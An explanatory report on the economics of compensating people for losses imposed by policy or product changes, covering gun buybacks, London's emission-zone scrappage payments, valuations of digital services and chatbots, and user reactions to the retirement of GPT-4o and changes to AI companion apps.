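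Suppose five people own the same model of rifle, which sells second-hand for 1,000 euros. The table shows the lowest price each would accept for it (willingness to accept, or WTA). The last column shows what the government would spend in total if it raised its offer just enough to persuade that owner to sell and paid every seller that price.

| Owner | WTA (euros) | Sells for 1,000? | Total cost up to this owner (euros) |
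|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, who has given up shooting | 700 | Yes | 700 |
| Ben, who rarely shoots | 900 | Yes | 1,800 |
| Clara, who hunts sometimes | 1,100 | No | 3,300 |
| David, who competes | 1,600 | No | 6,400 |
| Eva, who inherited hers from her grandfather | 5,000 | No | 25,000 |

At the market price of 1,000 euros, the government gets two rifles for 2,000 euros. Buying all the rifles except Eva's costs 6,400 euros. Including hers raises the total to 25,000 euros, because the other four owners also get her price of 5,000 euros. Paying each owner only the minimum they would accept would cost 9,300 euros in total, but then every owner would have a reason to exaggerate their attachment to their rifle.

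This problem would exist even without loss aversion. Anyone who valued a rifle at less than 1,000 euros could already have sold it, so most people who still own one either want more than that or have never got round to selling. An endowment effect would raise the price owners want even further.

### Buying from volunteers and paying for compulsory surrender

In a voluntary buyback, Clara, David and Eva keep their rifles. If the government bans the rifle and pays every owner 1,000 euros, it can get all five rifles for 5,000 euros, but Clara receives 100 euros less than she wanted, David 600 less and Eva 4,000 less. Raising the payment to 1,500 euros would cost another 2,500 euros. It would satisfy Clara but leave David 100 euros short and Eva 3,500 short.

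A ban also exposes owners who keep their rifles to prosecution. If each owner considers that risk as bad as losing 1,000 euros, a payment of 1,000 euros will persuade those whose WTA is no more than 2,000 euros to surrender their rifles. Four of the five owners then comply, but two of those four feel underpaid. High compliance is therefore weak evidence that owners are content with the payment.

Australia, New Zealand and Canada all chose compulsory surrender of banned firearms with payment, as Britain had after its bans in 1988 and 1997 (Reuter and Mouzos, 2003). Public Safety Canada's *Government of Canada opens the Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program* (2026) quotes the Canadian minister Gary Anandasangaree as saying that "participation is voluntary, abiding by the law is not". Canadian owners can turn down the money, but they must still surrender, export or permanently deactivate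 the firearm.

### What three firearms programmes collected

| | Australia, 1996–97 | New Zealand, 2019 | Canada, 2020–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned | Self-loading rifles, and self-loading and pump-action shotguns | Most semi-automatic firearms, and some magazines and parts | About 2,500 "assault-style" models |
| Payment | Listed values for new and used firearms | 95, 70 or 25 per cent of the pre-ban market price, depending on condition | Listed amount for each model, while funds lasted |
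| Firearms | About 640,000 surrendered | 61,332 surrendered or modified by February 2020 | Individuals declared over 68,000, and businesses surrendered or claimed for about 74,000 |
| Cost | A$304 million to owners, and about A$61 million for administration and publicity | About NZ$120 million in compensation (forecast), and up to NZ$35 million for administration | Budget of C$742.5 million, of which up to C$248.6 million is for owners |
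| Estimated compliance | About 43 per cent of a rough official estimate | Between about a quarter and nearly all | Individuals declared about half the number the government had budgeted for |

The compliance figures are uncertain because none of the three governments knew how many banned firearms people owned. The governments also didn't try the same ban with and without payment, so the totals can't show how much payment reduced resistance.

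Australia's state and federal governments agreed to ban certain guns 12 days after a gunman's attack at Port Arthur in April 1996. They funded a buyback of these guns through a one-year rise in a health levy on income. The Australian National Audit Office's *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme* (1997) reports that officials compiled the price list from magazine advertisements, recommended retail prices and advice from dealers. The average payment was about A$475 per firearm. In a survey by a sport shooters' association, about two-thirds of the members who expressed an opinion were satisfied with what they received.

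The states' combined estimate of 1.5 million relevant firearms was little better than a guess. The 640,000 that people surrendered included some that were already illegal, because officials had told the states that the federal government would pay for those too. The Northern Territory paid A$460,000 for 22 aircraft cannon, and a Tasmanian dealer received about A$2 million for five tonnes of machine-gun parts. A generous offer attracts people who have little use for what they are selling, and these sellers may not be the people whose resistance worries the government.

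New Zealand's parliament passed its ban almost unanimously in April 2019, less than four weeks after attacks on two mosques in Christchurch killed 51 people. According to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* (2020), 78 per cent of 438 people surveyed at collection events considered their compensation fair. The survey left out owners who did not attend, who were probably less satisfied.

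Police estimates of the number of newly banned firearms ranged from about 55,000 to 240,000. The opposition ACT Party's statement *$139m gun buyback a disaster from start to finish* used the highest estimate to argue that the scheme had failed. The lowest estimate must have been too low, because owners had dealt with more firearms than that.

Police had better records of about 15,000 military-style semi-automatics, because owners needed a special endorsement on their licence. They telephoned these owners, and by February 2020 had collected or accounted for 95 per cent of the guns, including some whose owners had applied to keep them. When officials know who the owners are, compliance can therefore be very high even if the payment is slightly below the market price. Nobody knows whether owners of unrecorded firearms complied at the same rate.

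### Why Canada's programme has gone more slowly

Canada began banning assault-style firearms in May 2020 but did not open its compensation programme to individual owners nationwide until January 2026. An earlier pilot had collected 25 firearms, and several provinces were resisting. The government set aside nearly C$250 million for an estimated 136,000 firearms, or roughly C$1,800 each, according to Global News' *Canada launches compensation program for banned assault-style firearms* (2026).

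Individuals had declared over 68,000 firearms by the March deadline, according to Public Safety Canada's *Firearms compensation program for businesses closes* (2026). Declaring a firearm is only the first step towards surrendering it, and gun control groups complained in November that nobody knew how many firearms the authorities had collected (Head Topics' *Gun control groups say Carney Liberals have not delivered*). That month the government told Parliament it would publish results only when the programme ended, according to Gunn Reid's *Ottawa won't say what its gun buyback has cost or collected* in the conservative outlet Rebel News.

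Rebel News' *Public Safety Canada lists $58.4 million in buyback payouts to gun owners* cites a federal disclosure. At the average payment implied by the budget, $58.4 million would cover about 32,000 firearms, fewer than half of those declared. But the disclosure doesn't specify the period the payouts cover, and the average may be wrong.

A court case has given owners a reason to wait. In March 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear an appeal against the 2020 ban. In June the government extended the amnesty that protects owners from prosecution. The amnesty had been due to end on 30 October, but it will now end 90 days after the ruling, which the government expects in 2027.

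An owner might be able to get C$2,000 for a rifle they value at C$6,000. If they refuse the money, they keep the rifle if the court overturns the ban, but have to give it up for nothing if the court upholds it. Ignoring other costs, refusing is the better choice if they think the chance of the ban being overturned is above one in three (2,000/6,000). An owner who values the same rifle at C$2,500 should refuse only if they think the chance is above 80 per cent. The owners who value their rifles most therefore have the most reason to refuse.

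Speed may have helped in New Zealand, where the scheme ended nine months after the attacks. In Canada, almost six years passed between the first ban and the national offer, which gave owners time to organise, sue and hope for a change of government. The comparison can't isolate the effect of timing, though, because New Zealand has no provinces that could resist and its main parties supported the ban.

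Canadian businesses submitted claims for nearly as many firearms as individuals declared, even though there are far fewer businesses. This fits Kahneman and colleagues' expectation that dealers would show little loss aversion over stock they hold for resale. A simpler explanation is that dealers can't sell banned stock, so a government payment may be the only way to recover its cost.

### London's scrappage payments

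A payment may also reduce opposition more if it is available when people first learn what they will lose. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, extended the city's Ultra Low Emission Zone to every borough on 29 August 2023. People could keep older, more polluting cars but had to pay £12.50 for each day they drove one. Most cars already met the standard, but many people in outer London depended on driving.

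The city opened a scrappage fund in January 2023 that paid up to £2,000 for a car. At first it was limited mainly to people on low incomes or disability benefits, small businesses and charities. That directed the money to people who would find it hardest to replace a vehicle, but a household slightly above the income limit faced the same daily charge and got nothing. For someone who drove every working day, £2,000 equalled only 160 days of charges.

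Opposition to the charge dominated a parliamentary by-election in outer London on 20 July, which the Conservatives won by 495 votes. In early August Khan announced that all Londoners with a car that failed the standard could apply for compensation. Applications opened to them on 21 August, eight days before the charge began. By then, many drivers had spent months opposing a cost they expected no help with, and drivers from outside London still couldn't apply.

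Wider eligibility from the start might have prevented some of that anger, but it would also have paid many people who could afford another car. Khan won re-election in 2024, and the scheme survived. We can't tell from these events how much the late payments helped, because drivers were also replacing their cars and getting used to the charge.

### Can a government combine a loss with a gain?

A government can also include compensation in the law that imposes a loss. Pierson counted compensation among the strategies behind successful welfare cuts. In the British polling data, a pension cut combined with an expansion had no reliable effect on support.

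*Policy Bundling to Overcome Loss Aversion* (Milkman, Mazza and colleagues, 2009) tested a similar idea with 168 participants in a university laboratory. One hypothetical bill would protect 60,000 acres of forest from logging but cost a community 100 jobs. A second would open 50,000 protected acres to logging and create 125 jobs. Other participants saw both proposals combined in a single bill, for a net gain of 10,000 protected acres and 25 jobs. The experiment used the same design for three other trade-offs, two of them with only 116 participants. The table shows the percentage who supported each bill.

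| Trade-off | First bill | Second bill | Combined bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and protected forest | 54 | 45 | 83 |
| Traffic delays and minor accidents | 58 | 38 | 84 |
| Power cuts and pollution complaints | 41 | 23 | 66 |
| Playground places and disease-carrying rodents | 37 | 76 | 89 |

Support for the combined forest bill was 29 percentage points higher than for the more popular of its two parts. The difference was smallest for playgrounds, where the statistical evidence was also weaker.

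Milkman and colleagues attribute the difference to loss aversion, but people without loss aversion could have voted in much the same way. Suppose 1,000 acres of forest are worth r jobs to a voter. If that voter weighs losses and gains equally, they will support

- the first bill if 60r is greater than 100, so r is above about 1.67
- the second bill if 125 is greater than 50r, so r is below 2.5.

Every value of r meets at least one of these conditions, so support for the two bills should add up to at least 100 per cent, and the actual total was 99 per cent. All such voters should also support the combined bill, since it improves both outcomes. If losses counted double (λ = 2), anyone with r between 1.25 and about 3.33 would reject both separate bills, and the total could fall well below 100 per cent.

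Only the power bills had a total that low, at 64 per cent. But in the printed materials, the text of the second power bill predicts 12 fewer pollution complaints a year, while the summary below it lists 12 more. If participants saw this version, many may have rejected the bill because it seemed to make everything worse.

The better evidence comes from how strongly people felt. Participants said how many hours they wanted their legislator to spend supporting or opposing a bill, with hours of opposition counted as negative. The averages for the two forest bills were 1 and −31 hours. If people had added up the two proposals, the combined bill would have averaged about −30, but it averaged 24. The results were less clear when the experimenters asked about participants' own time and money, as nearly half would commit none.

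In a second experiment with 314 participants, 31 per cent mentioned losses when explaining their view of the combined forest bill, compared with 66 and 56 per cent for the separate bills. Combining the bills seems to draw attention away from losses, though the combined bill also has no overall loss to mention.

None of the participants stood to lose a job or a forest, and no party or lobby was campaigning against the bills. The experiment therefore supports bundling more as a way to win over onlookers than as a way to satisfy the people who suffer the loss. To reduce their resistance, the gain would have to go to them, because a logger who loses work gets little comfort from a new job that goes to someone else.

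### When does payment fail?

Some owners want the particular object they have and wouldn't accept an identical one. The New Zealand police planned for reluctant "sentimentalists", and the Office of the Auditor-General found that giving up firearms distressed many people, some of whom had inherited them. Exempting Eva, in the earlier example, would cost the government far less than paying her 5,000 euros. New Zealand let people apply for permits to keep heirlooms and collectors' pieces, and paid up to NZ$300 towards modifying a firearm to make it legal. Owners had modified 2,717 firearms by the end of the scheme. But an exemption leaves the firearm, or most of it, in private hands.

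Payment also does little to satisfy people who think the rule is unjust. According to Canadian records quoted in Blacklock's Reporter's *Find 41% Of Banned Firearms* (2026), most owners "did not see themselves or their peers as a major factor in gun crimes". If they're right about themselves, they are giving up property to solve a problem they didn't cause. A larger payment would reduce their financial loss but wouldn't change that.

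Distrust of the government makes this worse. Dhaliwal (2026), in *Will Ottawa force gun owners to surrender firearms without pay?*, quotes Rod Giltaca, the head of a Canadian gun owners' association, who doubts that the government will pay the compensation it promised. His association opposes the ban, so it has an interest in that view. But owners who share his doubts will value an offer of C$2,000 at less than its full amount.

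Offering money can even strengthen an objection if people see it as an attempt to buy a right from them. Someone who believes they have a right to own a rifle may feel that accepting payment concedes the government's authority to take it. Figures from the firearms programmes cannot be used to test this directly, because they do not distinguish owners who refuse payment on principle from those who want a higher price.

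### What could compensation mean for a service?

Users of an online service usually own nothing they could hand in. The supplier can switch the service off for everybody, so it doesn't need to buy their cooperation as a gun buyback does. Compensation can still reduce what they lose and how much they complain. It could take at least four forms:

- A *refund* returns money for service the user won't receive. If someone paid 120 euros for a year and the service ends after nine months, the refund is 30 euros. A user of a free service gets nothing.
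- *Notice* gives people time to finish work, test alternatives and move without interrupting their business.
- *Data export* lets them take documents, settings and records with them. It helps only if another program can use the files.
- A *substitute* replaces what the service did. Free access to a similar product may be worth more to users than a refund, provided they think it is as good.

The best combination depends on what the user loses. Suppose the user who gets the 30-euro refund also has to spend ten hours copying files by hand. If they value their time at 20 euros an hour, the refund covers less than a seventh of their 230-euro loss. A tool that moves the files in an hour would save them nine hours, worth 180 euros, or six times the refund. Neither the refund nor the tool would help a user who is attached to something about the service that can't be exported.

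Businesses that depend on a service may also lose future income, which is much harder to price. Australia promised to compensate firearms dealers for lost trade as well as unsold stock, but its first guidelines were so vague that ministers had to approve a new formula in July 1997, less than three months before the scheme ended. When it ended, officials had processed very few of the dealers' 480 claims. A government that orders the withdrawal of a widely used service could face similar claims from every company that built a product on it.

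## What would people need to be paid to give up a digital service?

A business can estimate the income it will lose if an online service is withdrawn, but most people who use a search engine or a chatbot pay nothing for it, so no price or refund shows what it is worth to them. Economists instead offer people money to go without a service for a set period. The smallest amount a person would take, called their willingness to accept (WTA), serves as a measure of what they would lose.

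### How economists value something free

In the simplest method, researchers offer each person one randomly chosen amount, and the person accepts or refuses. If half of the people accept when offered $40 to go without a service for a month, the median willingness to accept (WTA) is $40.

Another method is an auction. In *How much is social media worth?*, participants bid the amount they would need to be paid to give up Facebook, under rules that gave them a reason to be honest. Suppose three people ask for $20, $35 and $60. The lowest bidder has to leave Facebook but receives the second-lowest bid, so the person who asked for $20 gets $35. Asking for more would not have raised this payment and could have lost them the deal. These were real auctions, and the average participant valued a year of Facebook at more than $1,000.

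*Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, 2019) used yes-or-no offers of money to give up digital services. Some offers were real, and participants received the money if they stayed off Facebook. The questions about whole categories were hypothetical, because it is much harder to check whether someone has stopped using every search engine. In 2017 the median user wanted $17,530 to give up search engines for a year, $8,414 for email and $322 for social media. The ranking is probably more reliable than the amounts, because few people have ever had to plan a year without search and they lose no money by refusing an imaginary offer.

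### A gap of twenty to one

In *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) compares WTA with willingness to pay (WTP) for the same services. He first surveyed 439 Facebook users in 2018. The median user would pay $1 a month to use Facebook but wanted $59 a month to stop, and 46 per cent of those asked what they would pay said they would pay nothing. In a larger, nationally representative survey, the medians for Facebook users were $5 and $99. The results for eight other platforms were similar, with the median WTA roughly 10 to 20 times the median WTP. In the mug experiments, owners asked for roughly twice what buyers offered.

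All these answers were hypothetical, and Sunstein doubts that either number measures value well. People who have always used Facebook for free may resent being asked to pay and answer "nothing" in protest. *Valuing Facebook* (2019), his earlier article on the survey, adds that a high WTA may be "a different form of protest". Someone who asks for $99 may be objecting to the loss of Facebook without having worked out what a month of it is worth. If so, the figure is a poor measure of benefit, but it could still indicate how people would react to a withdrawal.

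The puzzle remains when people are actually paid. Sunstein describes an experiment by Hunt Allcott and others with 2,743 Facebook users. The median user wanted $100 to leave for a month. The researchers took the 61 per cent who wanted less than $102 and paid a randomly chosen half of them to leave for four weeks. Those who left became slightly happier and less anxious, yet the median person among them still wanted about $86 to stay away for another month. They may have stuck close to the figure they first gave, and they may also have missed things that don't make people happier, such as political news, which they knew less about after the break.

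### What chatbots are worth to their users

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, for one month in return for a hypothetical payment. Each person saw one offer between $1 and $500.

| Survey | Users | Median WTA for a month | Mean WTA for a month |
|---|---|---|---|
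| December 2024 | 502 | $0.52 | Not given |
| July 2025 | 1,491 | $3.39 | $98.00 |
| March 2026 | 1,908 | $11.48 | $124.50 |

(The paper also gives the July 2025 median as $2.27 in places.)

The mean is nearly eleven times the median in the latest survey because a minority of users value these tools very highly. About 12 per cent of respondents refused even $500. Withdrawing all chatbots might therefore matter very little to half of users but a great deal to a few. Regular users had a median about $37 higher than infrequent users, and people who used AI at work wanted about $9 more.

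Multiplying the mean by 115 million American users and 12 months gives a total value of $172 billion a year. Nguyen's tracking page, *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the annual total at $183 billion as of July 2026. The total rose because there were more users, even though the average valuation had fallen slightly since March.

Only about 3 per cent of American households were paying for AI in February 2026, according to bank data reported by New England Public Media (2026). That is compatible with these large sums, because a person can refuse to pay for a subscription when the free version is good enough and still want a lot of money to lose both.

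The survey question also covered every AI tool at once. Valuations didn't differ significantly between users of different chatbots, and people who used several didn't value AI significantly more than people who used one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think this may mean that the tools are close substitutes for the average user. If so, most people should need less compensation for losing a single model than for losing every AI tool, although some users become attached to a particular model, as the protests over GPT-4o showed.

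*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment that paid people to stop using AI assistants. The 2,895 participants had used ChatGPT for at least a month, spent at least 15 minutes a day on it, and agreed to abstain from AI assistants for $40 a week. The researchers randomly assigned them to abstain for 14 days or one day, and used a browser extension to block the sites. They found that the longer break reduced loneliness and increased social interaction.

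The study can't provide a typical WTA because it offered everyone the same amount and included only people who accepted. But it shows that many daily users will go without a chatbot for a moderate sum. The offer, about $173 a month, was above the mean in the hypothetical survey, so the two results are compatible.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

Under all these offers, one person leaves the service while everyone else stays, whereas a ban or general withdrawal removes it for everyone. When people use a service partly because others do, someone who would need to be paid to leave on their own might pay to have it removed for everyone.

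Suppose a student would be $10 a month better off if TikTok didn't exist, but $40 worse off than in that world if she were the only one without it. Using TikTok is then worth −10 to her and being left out is worth −40. She will want $30 to leave alone, yet she would pay up to $10 for everyone to leave. If u is the value of using the product while others use it, and n is the value of not using it while others do, both measured against a world without the product, then

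- her WTA for leaving alone is u − n
- the product's existence is worth u to her.

When n is below u and u is below zero, she is in what *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) calls a *product market trap*. She chooses to use the product but would be better off if it disappeared.

In a study conducted in 2023, American college students, including 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users, gave the amount they would need to be paid to take a four-week break from the platform in each of three situations. The table shows the average amounts.

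| Situation | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student leaves | Want $55 | Want $47 |
| The student leaves after researchers have asked all other participating students at the university to do so | Want $39 | Want $37 |
| All participating students leave, including this one | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

About 60 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users would pay for everyone to leave. The averages and the formula above imply that being left out was worth about −$79 to TikTok users (−24 − 55) and −$53 to Instagram users. Bursztyn and colleagues asked students who wanted a world without the platform why they still used it, and the most common reason was fear of missing out.

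General distaste for technology companies doesn't explain the result. Students who were asked how much they would need to be paid to take a break from navigation apps wanted less money if everyone gave them up, but on average they still wanted to be paid. A navigation app helps a driver find the way whether or not other drivers have one.

The middle row of the table shows that the average user wanted nearly $40 to leave even with the other students asked to leave too. Many students would therefore like the others to quit while they stay on. A voluntary pledge could fail for that reason, while a rule that binds everyone would give these students something they say they would pay for.

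The evidence on what people would need to be paid to leave together is weaker than the evidence on leaving alone. Bursztyn and colleagues told students that they would run the campus-wide break only if two-thirds of a university's students joined. No university reached that share, so the break never happened. Students in the Instagram study put the chance of it happening at 45 per cent on average, and those who thought it more likely were no more eager to keep the platform.

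Selection is a bigger worry. Only 57 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users who started the survey agreed to take part in a break. Among Instagram users who refused, 39 per cent preferred a world without the platform, compared with 57 per cent of those who agreed. When asked directly, only 33 per cent of the TikTok users who took part preferred a world without TikTok, far fewer than would pay for a shared break. Users may find a month off with their classmates more attractive than abolishing the platform.

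### Could AI be a trap at school or at work?

The closest evidence about AI comes from parents. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked 993 American parents of teenagers what they would pay to give their child a three-month premium AI subscription, which normally costs $60. The parents could actually receive the subscription, and they gave a price for each of several scenarios in which between 20 and 80 per cent of other teenagers in their state used AI. The average price rose by $1.83 for every ten-percentage-point increase in use, or about $11 across the whole range, an increase of more than 60 per cent.

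About half of the parents also read that students with unrestricted access to AI had scored nearly 20 per cent lower in quantitative reasoning when they later took a test without it. This made parents much more pessimistic about the effect of AI on their children's skills, but it hardly changed what they would pay. It did, however, raise the share who said they would prefer that no student could use AI tools, to 57 per cent, compared with 44 per cent of the other parents.

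Follow-up experiments gave little support to the idea that parents paid more in the high-use scenarios because they took other families' choices as a sign that AI works. Learning that more teenagers used AI didn't reliably improve parents' opinion of its quality or reduce their support for a ban. About a fifth of the parents who favoured a ban but let their own child use AI mentioned falling behind when explaining why, making it the most common reason.

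The study doesn't establish that this is a trap, although it looks like one. It put a price on a subscription but not on a ban, so parents could favour a ban without giving anything up. The answers came from parents, and the teenagers who would lose the tool may disagree. Without the warning about test scores, a ban did not have majority support.

For work, the argument is more speculative. Suppose a freelancer writes ten reports a month for 300 euros each. With AI she can write 15, but once her competitors do the same, the price falls to 180 euros. She then earns 2,700 euros instead of 3,000, and would earn only 1,800 if she alone gave up AI. She would want 900 euros a month to stop by herself, but would pay up to 300 for everyone to stop. Her clients would object, because they benefit from cheaper reports. And if AI mainly saved her time without lowering the price, she wouldn't be in a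 trap. The higher WTA among people who use AI at work is consistent with both cases, since usefulness and fear of falling behind would each raise it.

So a high WTA is not evidence that someone would oppose a rule binding everyone. A person who refuses $500 to give up chatbots might value the tool itself, or might fear being the only one without it and vote to restrict it for everyone. To tell which, researchers would have to ask about both quitting alone and everyone quitting, as they did in the TikTok study but not in the generative AI surveys.

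Wishing that a product didn't exist is also different from supporting a government ban. Sunstein finds the evidence of a social media trap convincing. But when asked about Australia's ban for under-16s, he said that it depends on evidence about welfare and that the presumption should favour freedom until the evidence is clear, according to the UBS Center's *Why we choose what we do not want* (2026). Even if most users would welcome a general withdrawal, those who are better off with the product have a reason to fight it, and the company would probably side with them.

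## How have users reacted when AI products were withdrawn?

Most of the people who put a price on giving up chatbots knew that they wouldn't really have to. Users of GPT-4o, an AI model that OpenAI launched in May 2024, had no say in losing it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) calculates that GPT-4o had been the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days when OpenAI removed it in August 2025. OpenAI restored it within days and retired it six months later, so we can compare two withdrawals of the same product.

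### The two removals of GPT-4o

On Thursday 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. People protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and a Reddit post accusing the company of a "bait-and-switch" drew 10,000 upvotes. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on Sunday that GPT-4o would return. OpenAI restored it only for paying users.

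Altman also promised higher limits on GPT-5's reasoning mode and said that ChatGPT would show which model it was using. These promises suggest that some of the anger was about GPT-5 itself. People who got GPT-4o back didn't always talk to it. In September OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to a different model, regardless of which model the user had picked.

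On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, which gave users 15 days' notice. It said that newer models offered more warmth and more control over tone, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The company also faced several wrongful-death lawsuits that mentioned the model (Small, 2026), but it didn't refer to them in its announcement.

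A petition to keep the model had 21,900 signatures a few days after the retirement, according to Government Technology's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026). This time OpenAI did not give way. It kept a version from November 2024 available to developers who connect their own software to its models, but on 17 February it removed the version that had been updated to match the one in ChatGPT. Users could not store the model as people had stored light bulbs, but some built their own imitations, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (2026).

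### How many people still used it?

OpenAI's announcement said that 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, but it didn't say how many people that was. Press reports put the number at about 800,000, which is 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users. That could be too high, because fewer people use ChatGPT in a day than in a week. If 400 million people used it daily, 0.1 per cent would be 400,000. The press figure could also be too low, because a count for one day misses people who used GPT-4o only on other days.

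The low share of users who chose GPT-4o, 0.1 per cent, also does not prove that the rest preferred the newer models. Free users could not choose GPT-4o after August. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those who had the choice. Paying users also had to select GPT-4o, because OpenAI had made the newer model the default. Status quo bias usually favours an old product, but the change of default probably made it favour the replacement.

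The petition is just as hard to interpret. If the model had 400,000 daily users, the 21,900 signatures would equal about one for every 18, but anyone could sign, including people who had stopped using it or had never used it.

### What the protesters wanted

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from only 381 accounts that used the #keep4o hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 13 per cent of the posts expressed reliance on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and 27 per cent expressed attachment to it as a companion. The 6 per cent that expressed both are counted in each figure.

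One creative professional complained of lost investment, calling the loss of the model without notice "a huge blow to business". Another user, whose companion was called Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Lai thinks this belief helps explain why people protested instead of leaving. If a companion exists only inside one company's model, a rival's chatbot can't replace it, so users can only get it back by getting the company to reverse its decision.

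Lai also looked at how people described the change. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28 per cent demanded rights or fair treatment, compared with 15 per cent of other posts. Among the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced", 16 made such demands. Posts about lost choice were not clearly more likely to express grief or betrayal.

Lai suggests that taking away the choice turned private complaints into a collective protest. The posts are consistent with that, but people who already think in terms of users' rights are also more likely to describe a change as forced. Calling a change forced is also close in meaning to what Lai counted as rights language, which included demands for choice and consent.

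Wu followed the campaign for longer, collecting 61,846 original posts by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. A language model sorted the posts by the reasons people gave and the demands they made. About 22,900 posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it, and each could count towards two categories.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason (per cent) |
|---|---|
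| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37 |
| GPT-4o's style and the quality of its replies | 31 |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29 |
| No equivalent alternative | 28 |
| Wider social or ethical values | 25 |
| Personalised help and shared history | 11 |

In posts that made a demand, users asked OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility in 46 per cent of cases, to continue access in 42 per cent, and to provide compensation or a similar remedy in only about 1 per cent. A refund would therefore have done little to satisfy most of these protesters, even though many were probably paying customers.

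The percentages are approximate. Only one person has checked the model's sorting so far. They checked only how it sorted the reasons in 200 posts, and their agreement with the model was moderate to good for the main categories.

Neither study measured how ChatGPT users in general felt. Someone content with GPT-5 had no reason to post under #keep4o, so Lai's 27 per cent is not the share of users who were attached to the old model. Frequent posters are also counted many times. The average account contributed about four posts to Lai's sample and ten to Wu's. People may also exaggerate their grief or anger for a public audience.

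Results also vary with the language of the posts. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, classified 150 posts from the first 48 hours, mostly from X, and found expressions of attachment in 78 per cent of the Japanese posts and 38 per cent of the English ones. He attributes the gap to cultural differences in how people see themselves in relation to others, but he didn't test that explanation. His English figure is also well above Lai's for the same week, which shows how much these results depend on the search terms and the definition of attachment.

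### Were the newer models less empathetic?

Many protesters said that GPT-4o's successors were cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this claim in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, using 14 scripted conversations on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness. They ran each conversation five times on each of three OpenAI models, producing 2,100 replies. Another language model scored every reply from 1 to 10. The table shows average scores on three of the six measures.

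| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance, but the differences in recognising a crisis and taking care with advice were not. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for recognising a crisis fell to 3.6 in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. If the scores are right, protesters were defending a model that was worse at detecting when a vulnerable person was in danger, though more careful about giving advice.

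This doesn't prove that the protesters imagined the change. Keeman's own company makes the scoring system, and nobody had yet compared its scores with those of human clinicians. GPT-5-mini is also smaller than GPT-5.2, which most users had moved to by the time OpenAI retired GPT-4o, and a ten-turn script can't reproduce months of shared history.

Empathy may also be the wrong thing to measure, because a new model could be just as good at recognising sadness and still be less enjoyable to talk to. People interviewed for *Large Language Lovers* (2026), a study of relationships with AI companions, valued GPT-4o's humour and spontaneity and said GPT-5 lacked them.

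Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o was less consistent than its successors, so users remembered its best moments and found the newer models dull. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more than GPT-4o's, and its users never mounted a comparable campaign. Keeman and Keeman reply that far fewer people used o4-mini for conversation. That may be true, but they can't test it with their data.

### Replika and Character.AI

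Replika, a companion app with more than 30 million registered users, removed erotic role-play in February 2023. According to *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), it acted under regulatory and safety pressure and did not announce the change first. Users could still talk to their companions, but many felt they had lost them. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a comparison of Reddit posts in which this change provoked more sadness and more signs of poor mental health than the switch to GPT-5. In a related survey, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than a favourite app, brand or car, though less than a pet.

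In late March 2023 the company restored the feature for people who had signed up before February, a form of grandfathering.

Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations by late November. It first limited them to two hours a day. The company was under legal and regulatory pressure after the suicide of a 14-year-old user. Some teenagers were distressed at losing access, but Character.AI went ahead with the full ban.

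Replika's users and Character.AI's teenagers both lost something they cared about, but only Replika's users got it back, so attachment alone doesn't explain the difference. Replika could restore the feature to established users while still keeping it from new ones. Character.AI was responding to fears for the same teenagers who wanted access, and each one it readmitted would have added to its legal risk. The teenagers probably also had less money to withhold than Replika's adult subscribers.

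### Do notice and practical help reduce distress?

These cases are among the 30 changes to AI companions between February 2023 and May 2026 that Do and colleagues listed. In 20 of the 30, the company gave users no adequate warning, and in 22 it offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or temporary access to the old version.

The team also studied 7.1 million posts and comments from Reddit communities devoted to the products, written around the time of 19 of the changes. It compared the two weeks after each change with the 90 days before, and used three unaffected communities to account for general shifts in mood. After a typical change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10 per cent, which would raise a rate of 5 posts in 100 to about 5.5. The odds of suicidal expression rose by about 12 per cent, but that estimate is less certain.

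The reaction was stronger when a company removed or heavily restricted something that sustained the relationship, such as a particular model or a kind of conversation. Practical help also seemed to matter, since the immediate rise in expressions of loneliness was considerably larger without it. Poor notice made no clear difference to the immediate reaction, but expressions of depression increased faster over the following days.

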